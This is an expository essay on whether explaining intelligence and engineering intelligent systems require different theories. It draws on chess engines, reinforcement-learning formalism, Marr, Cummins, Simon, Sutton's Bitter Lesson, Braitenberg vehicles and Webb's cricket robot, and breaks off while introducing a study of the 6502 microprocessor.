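# Whether Explaining Intelligence and Building Intelligent Systems Need Different Theories

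## The two aims and the standard model of an agent

Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers of mind try to explain how people and animals perceive, learn and decide. Computer scientists and engineers try to build machines that do some of the same things well. The two lines of work have a common origin. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues recall in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that the idea that thinking is a form of computation helped to found cognitive science, and that artificial intelligence (AI) was one of the fields that contributed to it. Both also use the terms "agent", "goal", "learning" and "intelligence". Some researchers expect a single theory to cover minds and machines, while others suspect that concepts useful to engineers will mislead anyone who wants to know how a mind works.

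### One game, two questions

The best chess engines, which are programs that play chess, have been stronger than the best people for about twenty years. Stockfish, long the leading engine, searches a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best outcome against good play. Anyone can check that this works from the engine's game results, without knowing how a grandmaster thinks.

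A psychologist looking at the same board wants to know how a person arrives at a move. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* gives the usual description, which is rather like how Stockfish works: the player thinks of candidate moves, imagines the opponent's replies and the replies to those, judges the resulting positions, and chooses. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of chess skill this search explains. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* recounts that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that stronger and weaker players hardly differed in how deeply or widely they searched, but did differ in what they grasped of a position within five seconds. Later theories propose that experts remember many familiar piece patterns, linked to typical moves. Stockfish's victories don't resolve the disagreement, because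 it is about how people play.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested how well chess engines predict the moves people play, rather than how well they find the best moves. The test positions came from online games, roughly half a million for each band of player ratings. Versions of Stockfish weakened by a cap on search depth matched the human move 33 to 41 per cent of the time. The strongest of these versions best predicted players of almost every level, even though the weaker versions were closer in strength to weak players. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, reached 46 per cent at most. The researchers then trained the same kind of neural network on human games and left out the tree search. This program, Maia, exceeded 52 per cent. Adding back a little search, which makes an engine play better,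 lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Maia does not necessarily explain what Stockfish leaves unexplained, because it too was engineered to hit a target, though a different one. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied its successor, Maia-2, a single network that imitates players at any of eleven rating levels. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, with little difference between the novice and expert settings. The researchers then took positions where the novice setting blunders and the expert setting finds the best move, and retrained only the network's output layer. Best-move accuracy at the lowest levels rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The retraining supplied correct answers for similar positions,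 so the jump shows what one can recover from the internal states, not where in the network Maia-2 adjusts its level. Still, the novice setting encodes concepts that its moves ignore. Real novices may do the same or may simply lack the concepts, and we cannot determine which from a good match in moves.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, tries to explain how people choose moves. The researchers chose four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, partly because the complexity of chess makes it hard to measure how far ahead a person plans. The core of their model comes from AI: it scores a position by counting and weighting patterns on the board, then explores the most promising continuations first. They added random noise in the scores and a chance of overlooking a pattern altogether, which they interpret as a lapse of attention.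 Someone building a game engine would remove both, but the model includes them because people make such mistakes. When the researchers compared 22 alternative models, they found that they could not predict human choices well without a mechanism for oversights. The model predicted about 41 per cent of moves that were not used to fit it. With its parameters fitted to people's moves, it also partly predicted how long they thought (an average correlation of 0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54). Those correlations are modest, but they provide evidence about the process of choosing, which a score for matching moves does not.

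### Explanation, construction and their shared words

*Explanation* means giving an account of how or why a system has some capacity, and it succeeds if the account is true of that system. *Construction* means designing or training a system to meet a performance standard, and it succeeds if the system meets it. The standard can be anything measurable, including resemblance to people, so Maia counts as construction until someone shows that it also works the way a human player does. A *theoretical framework* is a set of basic concepts for posing and answering questions, with rules for using them. Heuristic search is a small example whose concepts are position, move, evaluation and tree.

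Researchers use "intelligence" and "cognition" inconsistently. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, proposes using "intelligence" to describe behaviour and "cognition" to describe processes. On this proposal, a system is intelligent if it acts, often enough, in ways that are general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. Views differ on which processes count as cognition. The mainstream view is that they are computations over internal representations, which are inner states that stand for things outside the system. Another view is that they are the processes by which living things maintain and organise themselves. By Coelho Mollo's definition, Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not intelligent, because it chose its moves rationally but only within one narrow domain. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six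 candidate definitions, including ones based on IQ scores, reward maximisation and predictive ability, and reports that none is widely accepted.

### The separation thesis in three strengths

Call the claim that explanation and construction need different theoretical frameworks the *separation thesis*. People can mean at least three things by it.

The weak form holds only that a concept that serves one aim may not serve the other. This is hard to deny, and accepting it requires accepting little else. Chen retells a precedent from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who argued that scholars were using "probability" for two things, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and an event's long-run relative frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. The same could be true of "intelligence."

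The moderate form holds that the concepts differ in current practice. This can be checked by looking at what researchers do, and the answer can change, as it has been doing in chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on playing strength and work on predicting human moves had drifted into separate designs, and it uses one neural-network design for both. Maia-3, built on that design, matches 57.1 per cent of human moves, against 55.9 per cent for the previous best. Leela gained over 100 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, where a major engine release rarely gains more than 50, and later beat Stockfish in tournaments. So at least some of the earlier divergence was habit. I would not conclude more than that, because the two programs share a design but little of their training. Maia-3 learned from human games, and Leela learned from games an engine played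 against itself. A network design is also much narrower than a theoretical framework.

In the strong form, the two aims require different concepts, so no framework could serve both. A framework that did both jobs well would refute this, and heuristic search is a candidate, since Stockfish and the four-in-a-row model both rely on it. A defender can reply that the model's explanatory power comes from its noise and lapses of attention, which were taken from psychology. The dispute is then about when additions to a framework make it a new one. Van Rooij and colleagues list frameworks, concepts and formalisms among the tools that AI can lend to theories of cognition, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form. Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, goes further and proposes one computational view for every discipline that studies intelligence. He starts by listing rival notions in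 robotics and engineering (physical, embodied, morphological and mechanical intelligence, among others) whose definitions, he argues, make no sense together. That list is some evidence for the moderate form. His proposal would count against the strong form if it succeeded, but Brock acknowledges that the principles that distinguish intelligent computation from ordinary computation have yet to be found.

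### The standard model, step by step

Much of AI research uses one formal model, an agent interacting with an environment. This model is central to *reinforcement learning*, the study of how a system can learn from interaction which actions bring the most reward over time. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the model that makes very few assumptions.

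The standard model of an agent begins with an *interface*, which consists of a set of at least two possible actions and a set of at least one possible observation. For a chess engine, the actions are moves, and an observation is the position after the opponent's reply. A *history* is an alternating sequence of actions and observations, a₀ o₁ a₁ o₂ and so on, that starts empty. The *agent* is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. The *environment* is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next observation.

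In each round, the agent function assigns probabilities to the possible actions based on the history so far, and an action is drawn according to those probabilities. The environment function then assigns probabilities to the possible observations based on the history and that action, and an observation is drawn in the same way. The action and observation are added to the history, and the next round begins. In the chess example, the environment includes both the board and the opponent.

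An agent in this sense is just its function. Abel and colleagues say they see no real distinction between an agent and a *policy*, a rule that selects actions given a state or a history. Two programs that return the same probabilities after every history are therefore the same agent, even if one searches a tree and the other looks them up in an enormous table. This definition may be enough for a designer, but it is little help to someone who wants to know how the system works.

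Histories grow without limit, so designers usually work with a *state*, a summary that keeps everything in the past that matters for what comes next. Whether a state is sufficient depends on what one is trying to predict. For playing chess, the current position is enough, with a few extras such as castling rights and a record of repetitions. But Monroe and colleagues found that their network predicted human moves substantially better when its input included the previous seven positions, and they suggest that people form plans that their earlier moves reveal.

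A *reward* is a number attached to an action and the observation that follows it. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. One common measure of performance is the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the next reward, R₁ the one after it, and so on. Two *value functions* apply this measure to a fixed policy. V(s) is the expected discounted sum from state s onwards if the agent follows the policy throughout. Q(s, a) is the expected sum if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy from then on. The two are linked: Q(s, a) equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state.

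Suppose a factory robot has a gripper that is either good or worn, and at each step it can work or stop for service. Work earns 2 with a good gripper and 1 with a worn one, and for simplicity it doesn't change the gripper's condition. Service earns nothing and always leaves the gripper good. If γ is 0.9 and the policy is "always work", the value with a good gripper is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20, and the value with a worn one is half that. Stopping once for service and then always working earns 0 now and gives the robot a good gripper from the next step, so its value from either state is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

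| State of the gripper | V, always working | Q of working | Q of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Worn | 10 | 10 | 18 |

The bottom row shows that the policy is poor. When the gripper is worn, service is worth 18 and work 10, so the robot does better to get the gripper serviced and then carry on working. The best choice also depends on the discount. At γ = 0.4, service from the worn state is worth about 1.3 and work about 1.7, so the robot should never stop for service. The two choices are worth the same at γ = 0.5.

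### A line that somebody has to draw

The example treats the gripper's condition as part of the environment's state, although the gripper is part of the robot's body, and treats the agent as only the rule that turns readings into commands. The arithmetic doesn't show that this was a choice. The choice has good precedent in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Its chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* lists a person, a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation among its examples of agents, and says that an agent controls the commands it sends to its actuators, the parts that act on the world, which may themselves be slow or broken. But the formal definitions don't require this choice. Abel and colleagues define both the agent and the environment relative to an interface, so the interface has to be chosen first. They also leave open whether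 the reward function is inside the agent or reaches it as part of each observation.

The *agent–environment boundary*, the line that decides which parts of a situation count as the agent and which as its environment, is therefore a good place to test the separation thesis. Until designers draw it, the model has no actions or observations, and so no policy to improve. Real systems may or may not have such a boundary. According to one school Coelho Mollo describes, cognition consists, at a minimum, in an organism maintaining its own organisation and boundary. If that is right, at least some boundaries exist whether or not a designer draws them, and the designers' concept may also help explain intelligence. He also describes more radical views, on which the body and sometimes the surroundings are themselves part of cognitive processes. On those views, a line drawn at the command to the actuators,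 or even at the skin, divides the very process that needs explaining. Designers would then be relying on a concept that explanations of intelligence have to give up.

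## Why building and explaining may need different concepts

If explanations of intelligence have to give up a boundary that designers cannot work without, then at least one important concept serves only one of the two aims. Defenders of the separation thesis can treat the boundary as one case among many and argue from three premises:

1. Explanation and construction have different standards of success.
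2. A concept can meet one of these standards and fail the other.
3. Where this happens systematically, each aim needs concepts of its own.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definitions, because an explanation has to be true of the system and a construction has to perform. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, gives an example from outside psychology. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them by the moon's gravity, and his explanation did not improve the predictions. A good tide table can therefore meet a harbour's needs without explaining why the sea rises.

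Both standards can apply to a single machine, so the distinction between them is not a distinction between minds and machines. Cummins points out that programmers can train a neural network to do a task they have no idea how to do themselves, if they have enough examples of correct responses, and that they may still have little idea afterwards how the network does it. They have then built the system but hardly begun to explain it. One researcher can also have both aims. Wachsmuth, in *The Concept of Intelligence in AI*, describes AI as an attempt to understand natural intelligence by building intelligent machines, and anyone with that ambition must meet both standards.

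### Marr's levels and two ways to sort a list

David Marr, who studied vision in both brains and computers, gave the best-known account of why good performance leaves so much unexplained. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, he distinguishes three levels at which one must understand any machine that processes information. The level of *computational theory* covers what the system computes and why that computation is appropriate. The level of *representation and algorithm* covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The level of *implementation* covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

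Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which computes addition. He explains why it does so by listing what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition. The register usually works on decimal digits, starting at the right and carrying, but it could use binary numbers and another procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as the register, even though the two are physically very different.

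Marr's middle level leaves more room for different procedures than the cash register example suggests. For example, insertion sort and merge sort both put a list of numbers in ascending order. *Insertion sort* goes through the list from left to right and moves each number back past any larger ones. *Merge sort* splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and combines the halves by repeatedly comparing their front numbers and taking the smaller. The two procedures always return the same list, but they can make different numbers of comparisons.

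| List | Comparisons, insertion sort | Comparisons, merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 8 numbers, already in order | 7 | 12 |
| 8 numbers, in reverse order | 28 | 12 |
| 1,024 numbers, already in order | 1,023 | 5,120 |
| 1,024 numbers, in reverse order | 523,776 | 5,120 |

The lists going in and coming out can't show which program is running, but timing it probably could, since insertion sort slows down badly on a reversed list and merge sort does not. Cummins describes a similar pair of machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in school, and the other adds repeatedly, so it takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. He calls this timing pattern an incidental effect, a by-product of how the machine does its job, and argues that psychologists study such effects largely because they can separate two models of the same ability. This evidence can mislead, because a third machine could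 multiply by the school method and delay its answers to mimic repeated addition. One might detect the trick by testing very large numbers or by disabling the part that controls the delay.

Marr had to use evidence of this kind against his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio designed two algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth by matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain uses something roughly like their 1979 algorithm, not their 1976 one. Both algorithms shared the same computational theory, so an account can be wrong about a system at one level and right at another. This complicates premise 2, because one has to say what a concept was meant to explain before saying that it fails to explain it.

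### Capacities instead of laws

Cummins holds that psychology mainly has to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language or planning. He rejects the view that scientists explain something by deriving it from a law. The McGurk effect, for example, is a well-confirmed tendency to hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to form. Citing the effect does not explain why somebody heard that consonant, because it only restates what happened in more general terms, and the effect itself still needs to be explained.

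Cummins holds that we explain a capacity by *functional analysis*, which breaks it into simpler capacities and shows how they combine, as a flow chart would. An assembly line can produce a car because each station can do one easy job and the jobs come in the right order. The analysis must eventually reach capacities that the system's own structure accounts for. Otherwise, Cummins says, we have no reason to think we have analysed the capacity as that system has it. For example, "compare two numbers, then shift one" is a good analysis of sorting, but it doesn't describe how a computer running merge sort does it.

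Useful technology can fall well short of this demanding standard. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, were the commercial success of AI in the 1980s. The preface to Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of a general academic journal, reports substantial agreement that these systems were a technological breakthrough and continuing controversy over whether they contributed anything to science.

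A theory of how the brain works can also fail to help people build machines. Early in his career, Marr proposed that the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, is a memory device for learning motor skills, in which each of some 15 million cells could learn over 200 patterns. He later thought that something like this might be correct, but he was still disappointed because, as he put it, the theory did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, but did not explain why or what the memory should hold.

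The two cases support premise 2 in both directions, though Marr interpreted his own case differently. He concluded that the theory of the cerebellum was incomplete as an explanation because it lacked the computational level, and that people who really understood how the brain detects a hand would be able to write a program to do it. If he is right, an explanation that doesn't help a builder is often just incomplete. Premise 2 would then hold for the partial explanations scientists have, but might not hold for complete ones.

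### What designers have to specify

Natural science is about how things are. Herbert Simon, who worked on both psychology and AI, wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) that designers are concerned with how things ought to be in order to attain goals. He held that one cannot reduce "ought" to "is", though he saw no obstacle to studying a goal-seeking system as a natural phenomenon without endorsing its goals.

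One of his examples is a device that counts to a thousand. It must have at least a thousand states and stay in each one until prompted to move to the next. A finely notched wheel with a ratchet would do, and so would ten electrical switches representing binary digits. The designer can pick whatever is cheap or reliable, but someone explaining an existing counter has to describe the mechanism it actually uses.

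Designers therefore work with several concepts that seem to have no place in an explanation. A *specification* states what the system must do. A sorting program, for example, must return the same numbers in ascending order. A *compute budget* is the processing time and memory available, and a tight one rules out insertion sort for long, jumbled lists. A *performance guarantee* is a limit that the designer can promise. Merge sort never needs more than 9,217 comparisons to sort 1,024 numbers, whatever order they start in. Systems that learn also have a *training signal*, the quantity that training adjusts the system to improve. For the chess program Maia, it was how well its predictions matched the moves people made.

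Most of these engineering concepts have a counterpart in explanation. Marr's computational theory looks much like a specification, since it also states what a system should compute and why. But designers and psychologists respond differently when a system doesn't match its description. If a sorting program returns a list in the wrong order, the designer corrects the program, whereas a psychologist whose theory wrongly says that people sort correctly has to correct the theory. Theories of human learning may also need something like a training signal, but psychologists have to discover it rather than choose it as engineers do.

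Limits on computation also matter to both building and explaining. Simon observes that a bridge in normal use behaves as a level surface, and that only an overload reveals the properties of its materials. He thinks adaptive systems in general are similar, in that their behaviour mostly reflects the goal and the surroundings when the task is easy, and begins to show their inner workings when it is hard. Limits that are a drawback for a designer therefore give a psychologist evidence about those workings, which is why the psychologists who modelled four-in-a-row needed a mechanism for overlooking patterns. Of the four concepts, only the guarantee seems not to help with explanation, at least when the question is how one particular person or program does something.

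The difference is sharper in chess. Cummins notes that playing intelligent chess does not amount to computing any single input–output function. Strong players choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on another day. He says that in practice the only way to specify such a function is to write a program that computes it, and that explanations are then hard to compare because each has its own version of what it explains. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had made the related point that "take the opponent's king" states the goal of chess but hardly describes the problem of playing it. A designer can avoid this difficulty by adopting a measurable substitute, such as winning games, but someone who wants to explain how people play cannot.

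### The Bitter Lesson

The cases so far show that the two standards can diverge, but Premise 3 requires that they do so systematically. The best-known evidence for this is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI and finds the same sequence repeatedly. Researchers build their knowledge of a domain into their systems, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying. In the long run, progress stalls, and the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit ever larger amounts of computation.

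Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as though the available computation were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more computation becomes available, and knowledge-based methods are often too complicated to take advantage of it. Sutton grants that researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but time spent on one is taken from the other, and researchers become attached to their choice.

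Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives four cases. In chess, Deep Blue won through massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, with programs that also used value functions learned through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. In computer vision, researchers discarded methods that looked for edges or particular three-dimensional shapes in favor of neural networks, which did better.

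Sutton recalls that chess researchers whose methods lost to brute-force search objected that it "was not how people played chess". He counts them as bad losers, and perhaps they were if the goal was to build a strong chess program. But the objection would have been decisive for a psychologist trying to explain how people play. Defenders of the separation thesis would expect the same objection to matter for explaining intelligence but not for building it.

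In 1977 Marr listed "generalized cylinders", a scheme for representing solid shapes, among the clean theoretical results of AI, and he based part of his own theory of vision on it. He also believed that once the computational theory for a problem was established, it would never have to be redone, as in mathematics. Sutton, however, lists generalized cylinders among the things the field of computer vision has discarded. A theory can therefore seem like a permanent result to someone studying vision and still be abandoned by people building vision systems. Engineers' loss of interest is no evidence that people do not represent shapes this way.

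Marr distinguished two types of theory. A *Type 1* theory gives a compact account of what a system computes and why. A problem has only a *Type 2* theory if many processes solve it together and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. He suggested protein folding as an example, and suspected that the grouping of visual features, and perhaps the grammar of natural languages, were others. Sutton comes close to treating all the contents of the mind as Type 2. He calls them "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to build in only general methods for discovering such complexity. A builder can accept that and let the system learn, but it is a serious loss for someone who wants an explanation because, as Marr warned, a large program may work while a simple theory of the problem goes unnoticed.

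### How far the lesson reaches

Theory and Practice's *The Bittersweet Lesson* records both positive and negative reactions to Sutton's essay. One difficulty lies in his own example of computer vision. He says that modern vision networks use only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern counts as the same pattern wherever it appears. That assumption is a symmetry, and Sutton includes symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. The winning method evidently still included some human insight into the structure of the visual world, at least when he wrote.

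Sutton's argument is also about the long run, and he agrees that human knowledge always helps in the short term. Much construction is short-term, such as when a company needs a working product this year on the hardware it has. Whether a concept is useful for building systems therefore depends partly on the deadline.

A reply that matters more for the separation thesis is that Sutton rejects putting the contents of human knowledge into machines but keeps search and learning. He wants agents "that can discover like we can". Search is also part of the usual description of how people think about chess, and learning is one of the capacities Cummins wants psychology to explain. Sutton also complains that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works, which is a concern about explanation. His essay therefore gives reasons to separate engineering tools from theories of what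 people know, but not from theories of how people learn.

More recent work mostly supports Sutton on performance but does not settle how far his claim extends. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) comments on the claim in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* without testing it. He judges that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks for what range of problems this holds, and suggests that work beyond that range may yield a different bitter lesson. An encyclopaedia article, *Bitter lesson*, cites two studies that come closer to testing the claim. One found strong adherence to Sutton's principles in twenty years of papers from a major computer vision conference, which is evidence of what researchers chose to do and only indirectly of what would have worked. The other examined reinforcement learning systems that learn a policy and a value function together. It found that general techniques for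 stabilising neural network training significantly outperformed improvements devised specifically for reinforcement learning across a variety of tasks. This supports Sutton more directly, although the techniques that lost were specialist engineering, not theories of human thought.

The chess research of 2026 bears more directly on the question, because the Chessformer design improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves. This result is consistent with Sutton's argument, which allows for better general designs, but it counts against inferring from his essay that building and explaining intelligence must diverge. The study of Maia-2 by Jiao and colleagues gives more support to the separation thesis. They detected human chess concepts in internal states that the network had developed through training, not from hand-written rules of strategy. The builders did not need an explicit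 theory of threats and weaknesses, but the researchers needed those terms to describe what the network had learned.

### Separate theories or separate selections

Even if the mismatches are systematic, it does not follow that the two aims need different frameworks. Bridge builders and astronomers use many different concepts, such as the safety factor (the margin by which a bridge must be stronger than its expected load) and the orbital period of a planet. The bridge builder also has a goal that the astronomer does not. But both use parts of the same theory, Newtonian mechanics, and "mass" and "force" mean the same thing in either job.

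Simon and Marr both give examples of this kind. An artificial satellite obeys the same laws as a natural moon, and for the purposes of those laws, Simon writes, "It is a moon." He adds that theories of the aeroplane and the bird can both be divided into the inner workings, the surrounding air and the relation between them. Marr compares studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Understanding feathers requires aerodynamics, which aircraft designers also need. The sorting programs are another example, since a single theory of algorithms provides the comparison counts that the designer uses to measure how much work a program does and the psychologist uses to predict timing.

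So premise 3 is false as it stands. To repair it, a defender of separation has to add that no common theory exists from which explainers and builders could each select what they need. Cummins gives a reason to think so. Newton could state a few principles of motion because motion is the same everywhere, whatever is moving. Psychology, like geology, studies special kinds of system, whose regularities depend on how those systems happen to be made and organised. Cummins remarks that nobody would want an axiomatic theory of the liver or of the internal combustion engine. If intelligence is like that, a brain and a computer program might share an ability but have very little in common inside, just as a weight-driven clock and a battery-driven clock both tell the time.

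Yet Cummins applies functional analysis to assembly lines and electronic circuits as readily as to minds. Capacity, component capacity and organisation are basic concepts with rules for using them, so by the definition adopted here they make up a theoretical framework that already covers both explaining and building. The framework gives researchers a way to look for an explanation and builders a way to divide up a task, but it contains no principles of intelligence comparable to the principles of aerodynamics. Brock, who wants a single computational theory, concedes that nobody has found such principles. The strong form of the separation thesis, however, requires that no such principles exist.

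## Whether building a system explains it

If intelligence has general principles, one way to look for them is to build systems and see which behave intelligently. Some researchers go further and claim that people come to understand a mechanism by making it. LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering*, part of an online textbook on cognitive science, traces this idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico. Vico thought that the Latin words for "true" and "made" had the same meaning, and he concluded that people could understand only what they had made. He therefore studied law and other products of society.

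Cognitive scientists who share this outlook practise *forward engineering*, in which they assemble a system from simple parts and watch what it does. Cummins's functional analysis starts with the behaviour of a finished system and works back to its parts. If building a system were enough to explain it, the separation thesis would lose much of its appeal. But a builder may want to explain either the machine or an animal it resembles, and an explanation of the machine may not explain the animal.

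### Two sensors and two motors

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg gave the best-known illustration of forward engineering in his book *Vehicles* (1984), a thought experiment about fourteen types of increasingly complex toy vehicles. One of the simplest has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor on each side that drives a wheel. A wire runs from each sensor to one motor. The designer chooses whether each wire stays on its own side or crosses over, and whether light speeds the motor up or slows it down.

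Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 5 and the right sensor reads 3. Let each motor's speed equal the reading of the sensor connected to it if light speeds the motor up, and 10 minus that reading if light slows it down. The vehicle turns towards the side with the slower wheel.

| Wires | Effect of light on the motor | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
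| Uncrossed | Speeds it up | 5 | 3 | Right, away from the lamp |
| Crossed | Speeds it up | 3 | 5 | Left, towards the lamp |
| Uncrossed | Slows it down | 5 | 7 | Left, towards the lamp |
| Crossed | Slows it down | 7 | 5 | Right, away from the lamp |

When light speeds up the motors and the wires don't cross, the vehicle speeds away from the lamp and slows down in the dark, and Braitenberg calls it a coward. If the wires cross, it turns toward the lamp and accelerates into it, which looks like aggression. When light slows the motors and the wires don't cross, the vehicle slows as it approaches the lamp and stops near it, as if it loved the lamp. If the wires cross, it stays nearby for a while but gradually turns away and leaves, as if to look for other lamps. Two wires produce all of this behavior, and nothing in the vehicle corresponds to fear or love.

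Braitenberg drew a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" from such examples. Inventing a machine that does something interesting is easier than working out from the outside how an unfamiliar machine does it. Inventors only have to follow the consequences of the wiring they have already chosen, whereas analysts have to search among all the machines that could have produced the behaviour. Braitenberg added that people who analyse a mechanism from the outside tend to overestimate its complexity.

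William Grey Walter, a pioneer of robotics, had already seen this with real machines. In 1948 he built his first two "tortoises", wheeled robots with two miniature radio valves, a light sensor, a touch sensor and two motors. In dim light a tortoise drove forward while slowly turning its front wheel, so it seemed to explore. In moderate light the steering stopped and the robot approached the lamp. In bright light the steering ran at double speed and the robot veered off. In front of a mirror, the robot jigged back and forth because the reflection of its own lamp attracted it while the glass blocked its way. Grey Walter remarked that anyone who saw an animal do this might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness. LibreTexts also quotes a *Daily Mail* report that credited the tortoises with hunger and memory.

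Building a system is a good way to correct this kind of mistake. Once somebody has built a machine with two valves and two sensors that dances at a mirror, the dance alone is no longer good evidence of self-awareness. The machine also shows how much of the behaviour comes from the surroundings, since it doesn't dance without the mirror. LibreTexts criticises functional analysis for tending to attribute complexity to an agent's internal processes when the environment supplied it.

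But invention is easy partly because many machines can produce the same behaviour, which limits what building one can explain. Two of the four wirings in the table make the vehicle turn towards the lamp. Someone who had watched a moth turn towards a lamp could build either vehicle and still be wrong about the moth. Observing the moth's speed would help, because one vehicle speeds up as it approaches the lamp and the other slows down. More complicated behaviour leaves more candidate mechanisms, and the builder usually stops at the first one that works.

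People can also build a machine without understanding it. In 1948 the psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a device that kept changing its own internal state until it settled into a stable relation with its surroundings. It had so many possible states that, as Grey Walter pointed out, an experimenter could not identify its circuit at a given moment without "killing" and dissecting it. Ashby had found it easier to produce the behaviour than to analyse it. Grey Walter used very few parts in his tortoises to avoid the same problem.

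Most of Braitenberg's own work was analysis, as Negrello (2013) recounts in *Valentino Braitenberg*. Over six decades he stained brain tissue, counted cells and traced nerve fibres to find out what brain structures do. For example, he compared the thickness of the fibre bundles entering and leaving an area to judge whether signals converged or spread out there. Invention gave him ideas about what a nervous system might be doing, but he still had to study actual nervous systems.

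### A robot that follows a cricket's song

In the 1990s Barbara Webb, who works on both robotics and insect behaviour, applied forward engineering to a harder task. Her robots had to do what a female cricket does when she walks towards a singing male of her own species, whereas Grey Walter's tortoises did not model any particular species. The female cricket ignores songs with the wrong rhythm. Webb hypothesised that a single mechanism could both recognise the right song and locate its source, although the female's selectivity naturally suggests that her brain does the first before the second.

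The hypothesis starts from the cricket's ears, which are on its front legs and joined by an air-filled tube inside the body. Sound reaches each eardrum both from outside and through the tube. The two waves combine differently depending on the sound's direction, but this helps locate the sound only around the pitch of the male's song. The eardrum nearer the male vibrates more strongly, so the nerve cell connected to it starts firing sooner. The female turns towards the side that fired first.

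A cricket's song consists of short bursts of sound, and each burst gives the female another chance to compare the two sides. If the bursts come too quickly, the nerve cells have no time to recover between them and neither side clearly fires first. If they come too slowly, she corrects her direction too rarely to stay on course. A female with this mechanism would therefore fail to follow a song with the wrong timing, even though no part of her brain is dedicated to recognising the right song.

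Webb built a wheeled robot with two microphones, a circuit that combined their signals in roughly the way the ears do, and a program for the turning rule. The robot drove to a loudspeaker playing an artificial song, but tracked it poorly when she altered the rhythm. When two loudspeakers played the song, the robot generally went to one of them rather than driving between them, although Webb had not given it a procedure for choosing.

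The robot showed that the proposed mechanism was sufficient, even with unreliable wheels and the echoes of a real room, conditions in which an idea that works on paper can easily fail. It also showed that ignoring the wrong song is not proof of a separate recogniser. It could not show that crickets lack one, so biologists had to study the animals themselves. In 2005 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig reported that walking females steer very quickly towards individual bursts of sound, much as a simple turning rule would predict. After hearing the right song, however, the females also steered for a while towards bursts that they would normally ignore. This suggests that a separate process recognises the song and makes the steering more responsive. These findings therefore support Webb's idea about how crickets steer more than her idea that recognition is a by-product of steering.

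LibreTexts quotes Webb and her colleague Richard Reeve describing Grey Walter's tortoises as "working models for understanding biology" that can also test specific hypotheses. This description also fits the cricket robots. However, their success doesn't show that they work the way crickets do, and the same limit applies to computer models fitted to human behaviour.

### Neuroscience on a computer chip

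Neuroscientists cannot check their explanation of an animal's brain against a known correct one. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoids this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The 6502 powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors of the main switching type. Other people had dissolved the packaging in acid, photographed the chip under a microscope, and recovered the complete wiring. They used the wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

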